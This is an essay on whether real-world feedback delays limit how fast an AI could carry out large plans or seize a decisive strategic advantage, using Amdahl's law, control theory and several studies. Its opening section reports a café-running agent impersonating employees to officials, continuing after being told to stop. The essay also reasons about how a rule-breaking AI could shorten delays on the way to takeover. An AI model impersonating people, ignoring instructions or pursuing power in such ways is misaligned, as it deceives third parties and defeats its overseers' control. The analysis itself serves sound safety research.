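# Real-world feedback delays as a limit on how fast AI can correct its plans

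## The claim that the world's delays limit AI

In debates about advanced AI, feedback delay is the time an AI system has to wait after it acts before it can tell whether the action worked. Language models already read and write many times faster than people do, and future systems may think faster still, but courts, customers, living cells and building sites do not speed up to match. Some technologists and AI researchers therefore argue that trial and error in the world will determine how fast an AI can carry out a large plan, such as curing cancer or trying to seize power. Others accept that the delays are real but expect that a capable enough system will seldom need to wait. The dispute goes back at least to 2008. It matters for AI safety because the delays may determine how long people have to notice and respond if an AI pursues aims of its own.

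### One round in Stockholm

In the spring of 2026 Andon Labs, a startup that tests AI agents by giving them real tools and real money, leased a café in Stockholm and had an agent named Mona, built on Google's Gemini model, run it. According to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*, Mona turned the lease into a ranked list of tasks as soon as it arrived: register the food business, get the landlord's approvals, and meet the deadline for a $13,000 deposit. After that, its progress depended on other people's schedules. *Food businesses*, from the business portal Verksamt, explains that Swedish cafés have to notify their municipality. The northern municipality of Boden asks for the registration at least two weeks before opening, according to its *Start a food business*. Mona's job advert went up on 1 April, according to Nova News' *Can AI chatbot Mona run a coffee shop?*,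 and the café opened on 18 April, according to Business Today's *Meet Mona, the AI running a real cafe in Stockholm* (2026).

The agent also needed a police permit for outdoor seating. It applied online and attached a sketch it had generated of the street, which it had never seen. The police sent the application back for revision, and a later version succeeded. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, quotes Andon Labs's account of the episode and objects that the police had never agreed to take part in an experiment.

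That exchange is one *round* of planning, acting, waiting for the result and correcting the plan. The round's *feedback latency* is the time between taking the action and having a usable signal of whether it worked, which here is the time until the police replied. It is measured in *wall-clock time*, the time that passes in the outside world. An agent that thinks a hundred times faster than a police clerk can do more thinking before the reply comes, but its speed doesn't make the reply come any sooner.

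Some rounds can overlap. Mona could advertise for baristas and order napkins in the same hour, because neither task needed the result of the other. But it could not correct the sketch before the police had objected to it, and it could not learn which sandwiches sell before it had staff and bread and was open for business. These are cases of *serial dependence*, where a trial cannot start, or even be designed, until an earlier one has given its result. The total delay is the sum of the waits when they come in series, but only the length of the longest wait when they overlap.

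Feedback delays also vary a lot with the question. Mona ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen with no stove, and a conversation with the staff was enough to expose the mistake. It took far longer to find out whether the café could cover its costs. Brooks (2026), in *The barista is human*, reported on 11 May that sales had passed $5,700 and that less than $5,000 remained of a budget of more than $21,000, but much of the money had gone on one-time setup costs, so the figures were little help in answering that question. Tuutti (2026) reports in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* that nearly seven months after opening, the café still had no profit and logged fewer than ten purchases on most days.

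The café is weak evidence that delay limits AI. A more careful planner would have asked about the stove before buying eggs, and Andon Labs attributes the ordering trouble to the model's limited context window, the amount of text it can process at one time. A better model would not have needed those rounds of correction. It is much less clear that a better model could have predicted, without opening the café, how many people in that part of Stockholm would buy its coffee.

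### The argument as premises

The argument about AI and power applies the same structure to a much bigger plan. The usual end point is a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead in power large enough for its holder to prevail over all opposition. Set out in steps, the argument is:

1. Ambitious plans contain errors that only action reveals.
2. Correcting those errors takes several rounds, and some of the rounds have to follow one another.
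3. Each round includes a wait that thinking does not shorten.

Conclusion: gaining power on this scale takes calendar time, however fast the AI thinks.

A hypothetical plan with six rounds in series and a two-month wait in each takes at least a year, even if the planner spends no time thinking. The delays therefore set a minimum duration for the plan, but they do not imply that it fails. That minimum depends on how many rounds have to run in series and how long each one lasts.

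The first premise is hard to deny for any plan that depends on other people or living things, though it leaves open whether there are two errors or two hundred. The argument depends most on the second, since a planner whose first attempt is nearly right will wait only once or twice. The third looks solid for a dividing cell but much weaker for a queue at a government office, where an applicant can telephone, pay for a faster service or cheat, as Mona tried to do. PYMNTS reports that Mona wrote to the alcohol licensing department under an employee's name, reasoning that officials would answer a human faster, and did the same under another colleague's name after being told to stop.

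### Kelly against instant nanotechnology

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, made an early and blunt version of the argument in his essay *Thinkism*. The essay now circulates in a later copy on Substack, but *Think Twice* (2013), a reply to it, dates the original to late 2008. Kelly quotes and answers a scenario from believers in a technological Singularity, a sudden runaway of progress after the first smarter-than-human AI. In the scenario, the AI absorbs the internet's spare computing power within hours, solves protein folding for artificial proteins in a few more hours, and emails rush orders to laboratories that synthesise proteins. Two days later a courier delivers the products, which assemble themselves into a device that can build more advanced nanotechnology.

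Kelly predicts that "not much" would happen the day after such an AI appears. He attributes the scenario to "a confusion between intelligence and work" and uses the term "thinkism" for the belief that thinking smartly enough about a problem will solve it. He argues that no intelligence could work out how a cell ages from the existing literature, because the literature lacks the necessary data. Experiments on living things take days, months or years, and physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would still need a collider. In his view, simulations do not avoid these delays, because somebody has to check each simulation against the real process, and that check takes as long as the process does.

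The scenario includes a two-day wait for the courier, but no batch fails. The proteins fold as predicted and assemble on the first attempt, and the device works. Kelly's objection is therefore about the number of rounds, but the number alone does not support his conclusion that readers "can relax". Ten failed batches at two days each would add about three weeks to the scenario. The delay would reach decades only if the rounds were long as well as numerous, and Kelly estimates neither their length nor their number. He also hopes that a superhuman AI would speed up discovery significantly, which is considerably more than "not much".

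*Think Twice* reduces the disagreement to how much observation a given mind needs to reach a given conclusion, and whether anyone can run experiments faster than humans are used to. On the first question, it argues that a higher intelligence might learn from ten experiments what a lesser one learns from a thousand. It supports this with cases where people had everything they needed except the idea. Ancient civilisations had the materials for a hot-air balloon, for example, but the first historic flight took place in 1783. Such cases show that waiting was not always what held invention back, but not how often an idea alone would have been enough.

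### Amodei's limits on the returns to intelligence

*Machines of Loving Grace*, an October 2024 essay by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, introduced numbers into the debate. He imagines an AI smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields, running as millions of copies, each at roughly ten to a hundred times human speed. He then asks about the "marginal returns to intelligence", meaning how much a project gains from more intelligence once something else is scarce. For example, an air force that has run out of planes gains little from hiring more pilots.

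The first limiting factor on his list is the speed of the outside world. There may be a limit to how fast cells, animals, hardware and people can respond, and experiments often have to build on one another. The second is a shortage of data. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose among them. The other factors are the intrinsic complexity of chaotic systems, which even a very powerful AI could predict only slightly further ahead; human constraints such as laws and habits; and the laws of physics. Only the speed of the outside world is feedback latency in the strict sense, but it often causes the shortage of data, since a bigger accelerator, for example, takes years to build.

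Amodei guesses that superior intelligence would bring 50 to 100 years of progress in biology in 5 to 10 years, a speed-up of about ten times. He rejects both the idea that it would transform the world in seconds or days and the idea that it would add very little. He reasons that perhaps one major discovery a year, usually a new tool for measuring or intervening in living systems, drives more than half of the field's progress. A tiny number of researchers make these discoveries, often the same people repeatedly, which suggests that the discoveries depend more on skill than on slowly working through experiments. Many could have been made earlier. For example, biologists had known of CRISPR, a part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realize that it could edit genes. Most of the discoveries don't depend on one another, so many teams can pursue them at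 once.

Amodei attributes the lack of a hundredfold speedup to serial dependence and the duration of experiments. He argues that experiments and hardware design have a latency, and that researchers have to repeat them an "irreducible" number of times to learn what nobody can deduce. He is open to 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years but "very skeptical" of 100 years in one. Although 1,000 years in ten is the same average pace as 100 in one, only the longer period leaves room for several rounds of animal experiments and instrument building. He is proposing a minimum duration, with no definite cap on how much can happen in parallel once that time has passed. His figures for medicine are consistent with this. He allows about a year from start to finish for a drug that works very well, so "a few tries" fit inside five to ten years.

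Amodei gives an extreme case of latency in a footnote. AI-driven medicine might double the human lifespan within the decade, he writes, but nobody would know yet because the people affected would still have to live that long.

Amodei says these are guesses. Two of his assumptions also affect whether the estimate carries over from medicine to gaining power. First, he assumes an AI that obeys the law and avoids harming people, so some of the delays he counts, such as the legal requirements on clinical trials, would not bind a system willing to break rules. Second, he expects further gains in machine intelligence to matter less than one might imagine, because other factors become the limit. That holds only if a much smarter system still needs about as many rounds. Amodei expects the limits to soften with time as intelligence "increasingly routes around the other factors", for instance by finding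 laboratory methods that replace experiments on live animals.

### The case that thought can replace experiment

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superhuman AI would be lethal to humanity. In the book's online supplement, they answer the objection under the question *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, first conceding much of it. If a shopping trip takes three hours, two of them on horseback, a car ten times faster than the horse still leaves the hour spent in the shop. Similarly, a civilisation that thinks a thousand times faster than ours would not produce technology a thousand times faster, because waiting would probably become its bottleneck.

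They then argue that a planner can trade more thinking for less experimentation. Old observations may already contain the answer. The planner can look for a quicker test that is just as reliable, run many rough tests together, or run one complicated test and use its ample capacity for thought to untangle the results. It can also build tools that shorten later rounds of testing. They give the example of a bacterium that responds to radio signals, so that an AI need not wait for laboratory staff to carry out its instructions. Or the planner can skip the test by building something that works whichever of its ten best guesses is true.

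Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a civilisation of great scientists and engineers thinking at 10,000 times human speed. At that pace, a one-month wait amounts to more than 800 years of thinking, and such minds would spend some of it working out how to avoid the next wait. The historical evidence is weaker than this picture suggests. Yudkowsky and Soares cite the Human Genome Project, which researchers expected to take fifteen years and finished two years early, having used improved methods to map most of the genome in the last two years. The researchers did find a bottleneck and widen it, but the project's total time fell by about 13 percent, and the rapid final stretch came after some eleven years of work.

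Yudkowsky and Soares also cite general relativity. Einstein completed the theory in November 1915, and its first test on new data came about three and a half years later, with the solar eclipse of May 1919 (they put the wait at eight years). They argue that careful physicists could already see that the theory was right, because it accounted for a known anomaly in Mercury's orbit. This is a good example for physics, where a few precise observations can single out a compact theory. But in biology, Amodei complains, data rarely isolate one effect from the ten thousand other things going on in a cell. How far thought can replace experiment probably depends on how well the available data can single out one explanation.

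Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that the constraint is real but "a lot weaker than it may intuitively seem". They don't quantify it. Those on their side of the debate propose four ways to reduce delay: drawing better inferences from existing data, replacing real trials with simulations, running many trials at once, and using faster channels to act and get results.

### How strong a claim, and about what

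The claim that the world's delays limit AI can mean any of three things, and evidence for one is often not evidence for another.

One version of the claim is that real-world data and social processes already set the pace of progress, so better-than-human intelligence would hardly speed it up. Amodei notes that Tyler Cowen and Matt Yglesias have raised this worry, though he doubts that either fully holds the view. It would be true only if human thinking already took up a minor part of the time that progress takes, and the 25 years it took people to see what CRISPR could be used for are evidence against that.

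Amodei's position is that AI would speed up biology by a large but limited amount. A century of medical progress in ten years would be the fastest change in the field's history, but it would still take ten years.

In the *mere postponement* version of the claim, the waits put weeks, months or years between the arrival of a sufficiently capable AI and its decisive strategic advantage, but do not prevent that advantage. Yudkowsky and Soares's concession fits this version. So does a bounded speed-up, since a planner that advances ten times faster than its rivals and is never stopped will eventually be far ahead of them. How much a postponement is worth depends on whether anyone uses the time.

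A two-year drug trial is good evidence that a plan that needs the drug will be delayed somewhat, but it provides very little evidence about whether AI would speed up medicine as a whole.

Slow adoption of AI is separate from feedback latency, though writers often discuss the two together, as the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor do in their work on the "speed limits" that the world places on AI. Adoption is slow when a café owner declines to let an AI agent do the accounts, or when a hospital takes ten years to change its procedures. Feedback latency affects an AI that is already in charge and acting. An AI that seeks power on its own need not wait for customers to adopt it, although it may still need people to answer its emails, sell it things and do what it asks.

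A shortage of computing power is another separate limit. It restricts how much thinking an AI can do and how many copies can run, and more or cheaper chips relieve it. Tuutti reports that on many days the fees for running Mona matched or exceeded the café's takings. Cheaper computing would fix that, but it would not have made the police answer sooner. The two limits overlap when an AI's plan requires many more chips than exist, because the AI then has to wait for somebody to build the factories.

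## How waiting time caps the gain from faster thinking

In the simplest case, the duration of a plan that proceeds by trial and error is a product:

total time = number of rounds × (thinking time + acting time + waiting time)

Acting time covers what the planner has to do in the world before the wait starts, such as filling in a form or mixing a batch of chemicals. The formula assumes that the rounds run one after another and all take equally long, which is rarely true of real plans. It is still useful because it separates the speed of thinking from its quality, which people tend to conflate when they talk about a more intelligent AI. Faster thinking shortens the thinking time in each round, while better thinking may reduce the number of rounds, and each round avoided also saves its acting and waiting time.

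### The ceiling on speed

Suppose a round takes 10 days of thinking, 20 days of waiting and negligible time acting. If the planner thinks ten times faster, the thinking takes 1 day and the round shrinks from 30 days to 21, so the plan moves about 1.43 times as fast. If thinking took no time, the round would still last 20 days and the plan would move 1.5 times as fast. The tenfold improvement therefore saves 9 of the 10 days per round that faster thinking could save.

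To get the general rule, take the old round as one unit of time and let p be the *thinking share*, the fraction of the round's wall-clock time that goes on thinking (a third in this example). Everything else takes 1 − p and stays as it was. Thinking used to take p and now takes p/s, where s is the factor by which it has sped up. The new round therefore lasts (1 − p) + p/s, and

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

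If thinking takes up a fraction p of a project's time and becomes s times faster, while waiting time stays the same, the whole project speeds up by a factor of 1/((1 − p) + p/s). As s grows, p/s approaches zero and the speed-up approaches 1/(1 − p). This is Amdahl's law, named after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, who used the same reasoning to argue that extra processors do little for a program if part of it has to run in sequence.

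| Thinking share of the old round | Thinking 10 times faster | 100 times faster | Infinitely fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.10 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| 33% | 1.43 | 1.49 | 1.50 |
| 50% | 1.82 | 1.98 | 2.00 |
| 90% | 5.26 | 9.17 | 10.0 |
| 99% | 9.17 | 50.3 | 100 |

Faster thinking alone can make a project ten times faster only if thinking takes up at least 90 percent of the project's time. That seems unlikely in biology, where researchers wait on mice and cell cultures, so Amodei's guess of a roughly tenfold speed-up there also relies on better ideas and on many teams working at once.

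The table also shows that the ceiling on gains from faster thinking depends heavily on the kind of work. Mathematicians may think for months about an argument that takes a few hours to check, so their ceiling is very high. The ceiling is much lower for the owner of a new café, who thinks about a menu for an evening and then waits weeks to see what sells.

A planner can also think while it waits, preparing a response to each possible result so that it can act as soon as one arrives. In the 30-day example, this brings the round down towards 20 days even for a slow thinker, but never below 20.

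### Fewer rounds

Better thinking can reduce the number of rounds of correction a plan needs. Suppose a plan gets a drug dose wrong by 50 percent, and each round of correction takes 90 days and halves the error. The error falls to 25 percent, then 12.5, 6.3, 3.1, 1.6 and 0.8, so getting below 1 percent takes six rounds, or about 18 months. A planner that removes 80 percent of the error each round goes from 50 percent to 10, 2 and then 0.4, which takes three rounds, or about nine months.

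In the same proportions as before, each 90-day round has 30 days of thinking and 60 of waiting. A planner that halves its errors each round and thinks infinitely fast needs six rounds of 60 days, or 360 days. The better planner needs only three rounds, which take 270 days at ordinary speed and 180 if it also thinks infinitely fast. In this example, a moderate improvement in judgement saves more time than an unlimited improvement in speed.

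Better corrections can keep saving time by reducing the number of rounds until only one is left, so they don't face the limit that Amdahl's law puts on gains from speed. Removing 90 percent of the error per round would cut the number of rounds to two, and removing slightly more than 98 percent would cut it to one. After that, the planner can save time only by acting without checking the result.

Speed can also improve quality, because a fast thinker can think more in the same time. Amdahl's law assumes that the amount of thinking stays the same. A mind that runs ten times faster could instead still take 10 days per round and do 100 days' worth of thinking. The rounds would be no shorter, but it might need fewer of them, at least where the existing data already contain the answer. People already make this trade when trials are expensive. The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* contrasts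 software engineers, who release code that doesn't quite work and then fix it, with the builders of space probes, who spend a long time on the design and fit general-purpose instruments that they can redirect from Earth.

### What happened when writing code got faster

Software development offers a partial check on the formula, because AI tools have greatly sped up coding while people still do much of the reviewing and releasing. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared each developer who took up an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier. They measured coding activity mainly by commits, which are saved and labelled sets of changes. Tools that complete code as the developer types raised commits by about 40 percent. Agents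 that work under the developer's supervision brought the cumulative gain to about 140 percent, and agents that work unattended brought it to 180 percent. Releases, the packaged versions meant for users, rose by only about 30 percent.

Comparing 180 percent with 30 percent is a little unfair, since Demirer and colleagues have no estimate of releases for the unattended agents. The like-for-like comparison is between 140 percent more commits and 30 percent more releases. In Amdahl's law, that means s = 2.4 and an overall speed-up of 1.3, so writing code takes up about 40 percent of the time needed to produce a release. That figure is believable, but it doesn't test the law, because the share is the equation's only unknown and can be chosen to fit any pair of numbers in which releases grow less than commits.

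A better test uses several stages, and Demirer and colleagues have six: lines of code, files, commits, pull requests (proposed changes that other developers review before they go into the shared code), projects and releases. In their model, each stage combines the output of the stage before it with fresh effort, mostly human. If the earlier output grows by a factor A, the next stage grows by

[θA^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ)

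where θ is the weight of the earlier output. The exponent ρ equals (σ − 1)/σ, and σ, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily more of the earlier output can make up for a lack of human effort. When σ is 0.5, the expression reduces to 1/((1 − θ) + θ/A), which is Amdahl's law with θ as the thinking share.

Demirer and colleagues estimate σ at about 0.25 and θ at about 0.75. With these values, unlimited growth at one stage multiplies the output of the next by at most 1.6, whereas Amdahl's law with the same θ would allow a factor of 4. They fitted both values to the code-completion tools alone, where the gains shrink from 228 percent more lines to 36 percent more commits and 10 percent more releases. Users of the supervised agents gained far more files, commits and pull requests than the model predicts with these values, and the researchers conclude that the agents also help at later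 stages. If so, the share of the work that AI can speed up is growing, and a ceiling calculated from the tools of 2022 would already be too low.

Waiting is only one possible reason for the gap. Much of it may come from a shortage of reviewers' time, which a firm can ease by hiring, rather than from a delay that every change must go through. Agents write wordier code, which inflates the line count, although the average commit did not get smaller. Some developers probably adopt a tool just as they enter a busy period. Those who adopted Docker, a packaging tool unrelated to AI, were still making 23 percent more commits months later. Releases also lag behind the code that goes into them, and some developers may have no reason to release more often.

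After a product is released, users still have to decide whether they want it. Apple's store gained 30,000 to 50,000 new apps a month before early 2025 and about 100,000 a month by April 2026. Yet the number of ratings that each month's new apps collected in their first three months stayed roughly level from 2024 to 2025, and a growing share of apps attracted almost no users. Demirer and colleagues cannot tell whether the additional apps are poor or people had no way of finding them. In either case, developers ran many more trials without a matching increase in response from users.

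*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed the records of 802 developers at one mid-sized software firm. In June 2025 the firm's chief technology officer told them to double their merged pull requests with the help of AI. By April 2026 they had roughly done so, and the firm's total volume of pull requests had grown 3.1-fold, while the number of people reviewing them had grown 1.5-fold. After allowing for size, pull requests that the firm labelled as AI-written took about 20 percent longer to get from first human review to merging than others by the same author in the same month.

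Amdahl's law assumes a fixed waiting time, but when everyone's thinking speeds up at once, more work joins the same queue and the wait can grow. If the 20-day wait in the earlier example grew by 20 percent, a planner thinking ten times faster would take 25 days per round instead of 21, and its speed-up would fall from 1.43 to 1.2.

Human review never got faster, so the firm kept pace mostly by having people review a smaller share of pull requests. The share that any human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39 to 21 percent. Automated review rose from about 19 to 84 percent. Among changes that did get a human review with written comments, the slowest tenth took more than 73 hours from start to finish in 2026, compared with about 63 before the surge.

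It is hard to say whether the firm lost anything by skipping the review. The proportion of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, but as He and colleagues point out, that measure misses defects nobody has noticed yet. If a fault takes a year to surface, skipping the review moves the wait for feedback to a later and possibly more expensive point. The comparison between AI-written and other changes shows only a correlation, and the firm had unlimited budgets for AI tools, so other companies may see smaller gains.

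Human review seems to be thinning elsewhere too. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers open-source projects in AI research, with 54,000 to 162,000 merged pull requests per quarter. People other than the author typically reviewed a smaller share of the AI-written pull requests than of the rest, by a median of 8.1 percentage points, and reviewers' comments per thousand lines declined for every kind of pull request. Developers disagree about whether this is a problem. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) describes one camp that sees human deliberation as the bottleneck and another that wants people accountable at every step. StrongDM, a firm in the first camp, instructs its agents that "Code must not be reviewed by humans."

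In the coding studies, a large gain at one stage led to a much smaller gain in finished work, which supports the general argument. The studies are of little help in estimating how much waiting limits the gain in other fields. They also show that people under pressure sometimes skip a wait and give up the information it would have provided.

### A model of search with slow tests

Hendrik Luuk, a researcher at the drug company Pfizer, models the other half of the problem, the number of rounds, in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026). In the simulation, an agent makes progress by testing hypotheses one at a time. Thinking takes no time, so every agent is at the infinite-speed limit of Amdahl's law. Agents differ only in how well they choose what to test.

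Some of the hypotheses in the agent's pool would improve its position and the rest lead nowhere. Intelligence is a number β between 0 and 1, the probability that the agent picks the best hypothesis available. Otherwise it picks at random, and its chance of success is then r, the productive share of the pool. The chance that any given test is a productive one is

π(β) = β + (1 − β)r

For two agents that face the same pool, the ratio of these chances tells how much sooner the smarter one can expect its next success:

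M = [β_high + (1 − β_high)r] / [β_low + (1 − β_low)r]

Luuk gives a "regular" agent a β of 0.1 and a superintelligent one a β of 0.9. If every hypothesis is productive, r is 1 and the superintelligent agent's advantage, M, is also 1, because neither agent can choose badly. If one in twenty is productive, M is 0.905/0.145, or about 6.2. As the productive share approaches zero, M approaches 0.9/0.1 = 9, which it cannot exceed however hard the problem is.

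The simulation's pool has 100 real hypotheses, and the value of each depends on which others the agent has accepted. Some become testable only after the agent has confirmed earlier ones. Luuk adds up to nine useless hypotheses for every real one and runs each of six scenarios 100 times, timing each run until the agent has made every gain it can reach. In two of the scenarios, ten of the hypotheses also require a long wait for authorisation, which Luuk includes to model institutional safeguards.

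| Scenario | Time per test | Useless hypotheses per real one | Known at the start | Regular agent's total time | Superintelligent agent's total time | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most knowledge in place, no added noise | 1 | 0 | 70% | 22.0 | 12.2 | 1.8 |
| Most knowledge in place, noisy | 1 | 3 | 70% | 97.8 | 13.1 | 7.5 |
| Digital | 1 | 9 | 10% | 90.3 | 10.5 | 8.6 |
| Digital, with authorisation delays | 1 | 9 | 10% | 146 | 51.5 | 2.8 |
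| Physical | 100 | 9 | 10% | 8,753 | 979 | 8.9 |
| Physical, with authorisation delays | 100 | 9 | 10% | 10,093 | 1,846 | 5.5 |

Luuk argues that these numbers pose a dilemma for anyone who expects a superintelligent AI to take over within days. A large multiplier appears where the search is hard, but in the physical world a hard search also means slow tests. In the top two rows, added noise raises the multiplier from 1.8 to 7.5, even though the superintelligent agent gets slightly slower. Its advantage grows only because the regular agent wastes most of its tests. The physical scenario has the largest multiplier in the table. If one unit of time is a day, the regular agent needs about 24 years there and the superintelligent one about 2.7. That gain is enormous, but 2.7 years is still far too long for a takeover in days. An agent that always chose the best hypothesis would save only another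 77 days.

Luuk accepts that the dilemma doesn't apply to the digital scenario. The search there is just as noisy and the multiplier nearly as large, but each test takes a hundredth of the time.

The figure of 9 deserves less weight than the dilemma because it follows from setting one agent's β at 0.1 and the other's at 0.9, and nobody has measured β for a human scientist or an AI. Luuk also runs weaker baselines. In the physical scenario, the superintelligent agent is 55 times faster than an agent with a β of 0.009 and 82 times faster than an almost random searcher. Because β cannot exceed 1, the choice of baseline limits how large the advantage can be. The total of 979 units is more informative. It comes from roughly ten tests of 100 units each, which is the product of rounds and waiting time from the start of this section, and it depends on three assumptions about testing.

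In the model, the duration of a test never changes, whatever the agent learns. Luuk calls this the model's strongest structural commitment and defends it by arguing that a new testing method must itself go through slow tests. But once the method has been tested, it can shorten the tests that follow. Suppose a plan needs ten tests of 100 days each, or 1,000 days in total. If the agent first takes 200 days to develop a method that cuts each test to 20 days, the ten tests take another 200 days and the agent finishes in 400. Luuk acknowledges that better instruments could make later tests much faster and that the simulation leaves this out.

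The agent also runs its tests one at a time. Luuk replies that parallel trials produce more results per month but don't shorten the wait for any one result, and that large experimental programmes require resources and permissions an AI may not have. Both points are fair, but the model adds up the waits for all the tests, even those that don't depend on one another. With enough laboratories, the longest chain of dependent tests would set the minimum total wait, and that chain may be much shorter than ten tests. Parallel testing would also help the poor guesser most, since it could try its bad ideas alongside its good ones.

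In Luuk's model, reasoning alone never produces knowledge, because a hypothesis counts as known only once an experiment has accepted it. Luuk cites the Higgs boson, which physicists predicted in 1964 and detected in 2012. Requiring an experiment may be right for a philosophy of science, but an agent with a plan needs only enough confidence to act. It can act on an unconfirmed prediction if the expected gain is worth the risk. Each test in the model also returns only a yes or no about one hypothesis. Luuk argues that richer results would add little, because the perfect chooser already wastes almost no tests. But the perfect chooser still needs a separate test for each success, so an experiment that settled three hypotheses together would bring the total number of tests below the model's supposed minimum.

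These assumptions all make the wait look longer than it might be. One simplification has the opposite effect, because when the agent chooses well, it knows in advance exactly what an untested hypothesis will yield. An agent that had to estimate yields from incomplete evidence would choose worse and take more rounds. On balance, the model gives good support for the claim that superior intelligence can be very valuable and still slow, but only weak support for any particular number of years.

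### When the target moves

So far, the error has stayed the same size while the planner waited. A drug dose that is 25 percent too high today will still be 25 percent too high in three months, so the delay only postpones the correction. But many problems, such as an epidemic or a fault spreading through a network, get worse during the wait.

If an error doubles every 10 days, it grows eightfold during a 30-day wait. A planner that removes half the error at the end of each wait is left with four times what it had at the start of the round, and one that removes 80 percent is left with 1.6 times, so the error grows every round. To shrink it, a planner has to remove more than seven-eighths of the error each round. With a 10-day wait, the error only doubles between corrections, so the 80 percent planner reduces it to 0.4 of its starting size each round, and the planner that removes half keeps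 it constant. These two planners differed by nine months against a stationary target, but when the error grows between corrections, the length of the wait determines whether they succeed at all.

This assumes that the planner has a current measurement of the error when it acts. More often, the result that arrives on day 30 describes the error on day 0. If the error doubles every 10 days, it has grown eightfold by then, and a planner that corrects only for the reported error removes one-eighth of it. To remove the rest, the planner has to predict the growth, and a small mistake in the prediction can leave a large error. If it estimates the doubling time as 11 days instead of 10, it will expect growth by a factor of 6.6, correct for that much, and leave an error 1.4 times the original size.

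Control theory, the mathematics of steering a system by feedback, has exact versions of this limit. If deviations grow at a rate a, a controller that only pushes back in proportion to the latest reading cannot stabilise the system once the delay τ exceeds 1/a, or about 1.44 doubling times. With a 10-day doubling time, that is a little over 14 days. A controller with a good model of the system can cope with longer delays by predicting the present state from old readings, but it becomes more sensitive to errors in those readings. With any linear controller, reading errors at some frequency will show up in the system at least e^(aτ) times as large. For a 30-day delay and a 10-day doubling time, that factor is 8, which is also how much an uncorrected deviation grows during the delay.

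In his well-known lecture *Respect the Unstable*, the control engineer Gunter Stein warned that feedback that suppresses disturbances at some frequencies must amplify them at others, and that instability makes this tradeoff worse. For an AI, this implies that better prediction can replace fast feedback up to a point, but the accuracy it needs rises exponentially with the delay.

Machine learning research has found that the effect of delay also depends on whether the setting is stable or may change. In *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback*, Joulani, György and Szepesvári (2013) studied programs that make a long series of decisions and learn from the results as they arrive. The usual measure of failure is regret, the gap between the program's total loss and that of the best single choice in hindsight. Delay adds to the regret in stochastic problems, where chance produces the results according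 to fixed odds, but multiplies it in adversarial problems, where the results may follow any pattern, including the worst one for the program.

Delayed results can increase regret much more in the adversarial case than when the odds are fixed. As a rough example, suppose a program makes 10,000 decisions and would have a regret of about 100, the square root of that number, if it saw every result immediately. Now suppose each result arrives 99 decisions late. If the odds are fixed, the late results are still useful, so regret rises by roughly the number of decisions the program made before any results arrived, to around 200. In the adversarial case, one standard remedy is to run 100 copies of the program in rotation, so that each copy gets the result of its last decision before making another. But each copy then learns from only 100 decisions and has a regret of about 10, which makes the total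 about 1,000.

In this theory, "adversarial" describes the worst case and doesn't require an actual opponent. Real opponents seldom create the worst case. A rival company or government agency trying to thwart a plan has to find out what the planner is doing and wait for its own results, so the loss from delay against such an opponent is probably somewhere between the sum and the product.

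## How long institutions, markets, courts and physical systems take to respond

The calculations so far have used invented waits of 20, 60 and 90 days. Real waits range from a few microseconds on a stock exchange to more than ten years for the slowest environmental reviews. Whether anyone can shorten a wait depends mostly on its cause, and two waits of the same length can have different causes.

### Four parts of a delay

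Most feedback delays come from some mix of four things: a physical process, a queue or procedure, the time needed to gather enough evidence to tell signal from noise, and other people's choice of when to answer. These can overlap, so the total delay may be shorter than their sum.

The physical process is the part of a delay that would remain even if everyone involved dropped their other work. Cells have to divide, concrete has to harden and a signal has to cross a cable. A government order to work through the night doesn't make a laboratory's cells divide faster. Money helps when the work can be split among more machines or crews, so it speeds up building a factory more than raising a mouse. More thinking can't speed up a given process, but it may find a different one that does the same job.

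Cases wait in queues while nobody works on them, and procedures add waiting periods fixed by rule, such as a month for public objections. Money and authority do the most to shorten these delays. Money can pay for more staff or faster processing, and people with authority can change the rules or move a case to the front. Careful thought mostly helps avoid repeat applications. For example, an accurate sketch of the street might have spared Mona a second application to the Stockholm police.

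Gathering evidence takes time because results vary by chance, and a planner needs enough of them to tell a real effect from that variation. With more money, the planner can collect bigger samples. With more thought, it can choose a more sensitive measurement or learn more from the same data. People with the authority to set the standard of proof can lower it, but this leads to more mistakes.

The rest of the delay comes from people who could answer today but don't. For example, a customer may put off a purchase, or a defendant may stall because delay helps its case. Persuasion or a better offer can get a faster answer. Someone with authority can also set a deadline, but people who are forced to decide by then may refuse.

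### Patents, power plants and environmental reviews

Patent applications spend most of their time in a queue. Squires (2026), who directs the U.S. Patent and Trademark Office, told Congress in March that the office took an average of 22.2 months to send a first answer and 27.9 months to finish with an application (*Oversight of the U.S. Patent and Trademark Office*). According to the legal scholars Michael Frakes and Melissa Wasserman, an examiner spends an average of about 19 hours on an application.

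Little's law states that when a queue is roughly stable, the average wait equals the number of cases in it divided by the rate at which new ones arrive. The USPTO (2026) had 776,995 unexamined applications in April 2026 and receives about 475,000 a year, which implies an average wait of 1.6 years, or just under 20 months. That is most of the measured average, which is higher partly because the office has been clearing its oldest cases. An application that has waited three years enters the average only when an examiner answers it, so clearing the backlog raises the average before lowering it.

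The 27.9-month total includes the time the office spends waiting for the applicant to reply, according to the USPTO's *Patents data at a glance*. Applicants can also pay for prioritized examination. The office takes a median of 34 days to decide petitions for it and grants 93 percent of them, according to the USPTO's *Advancement of examination petitions*.

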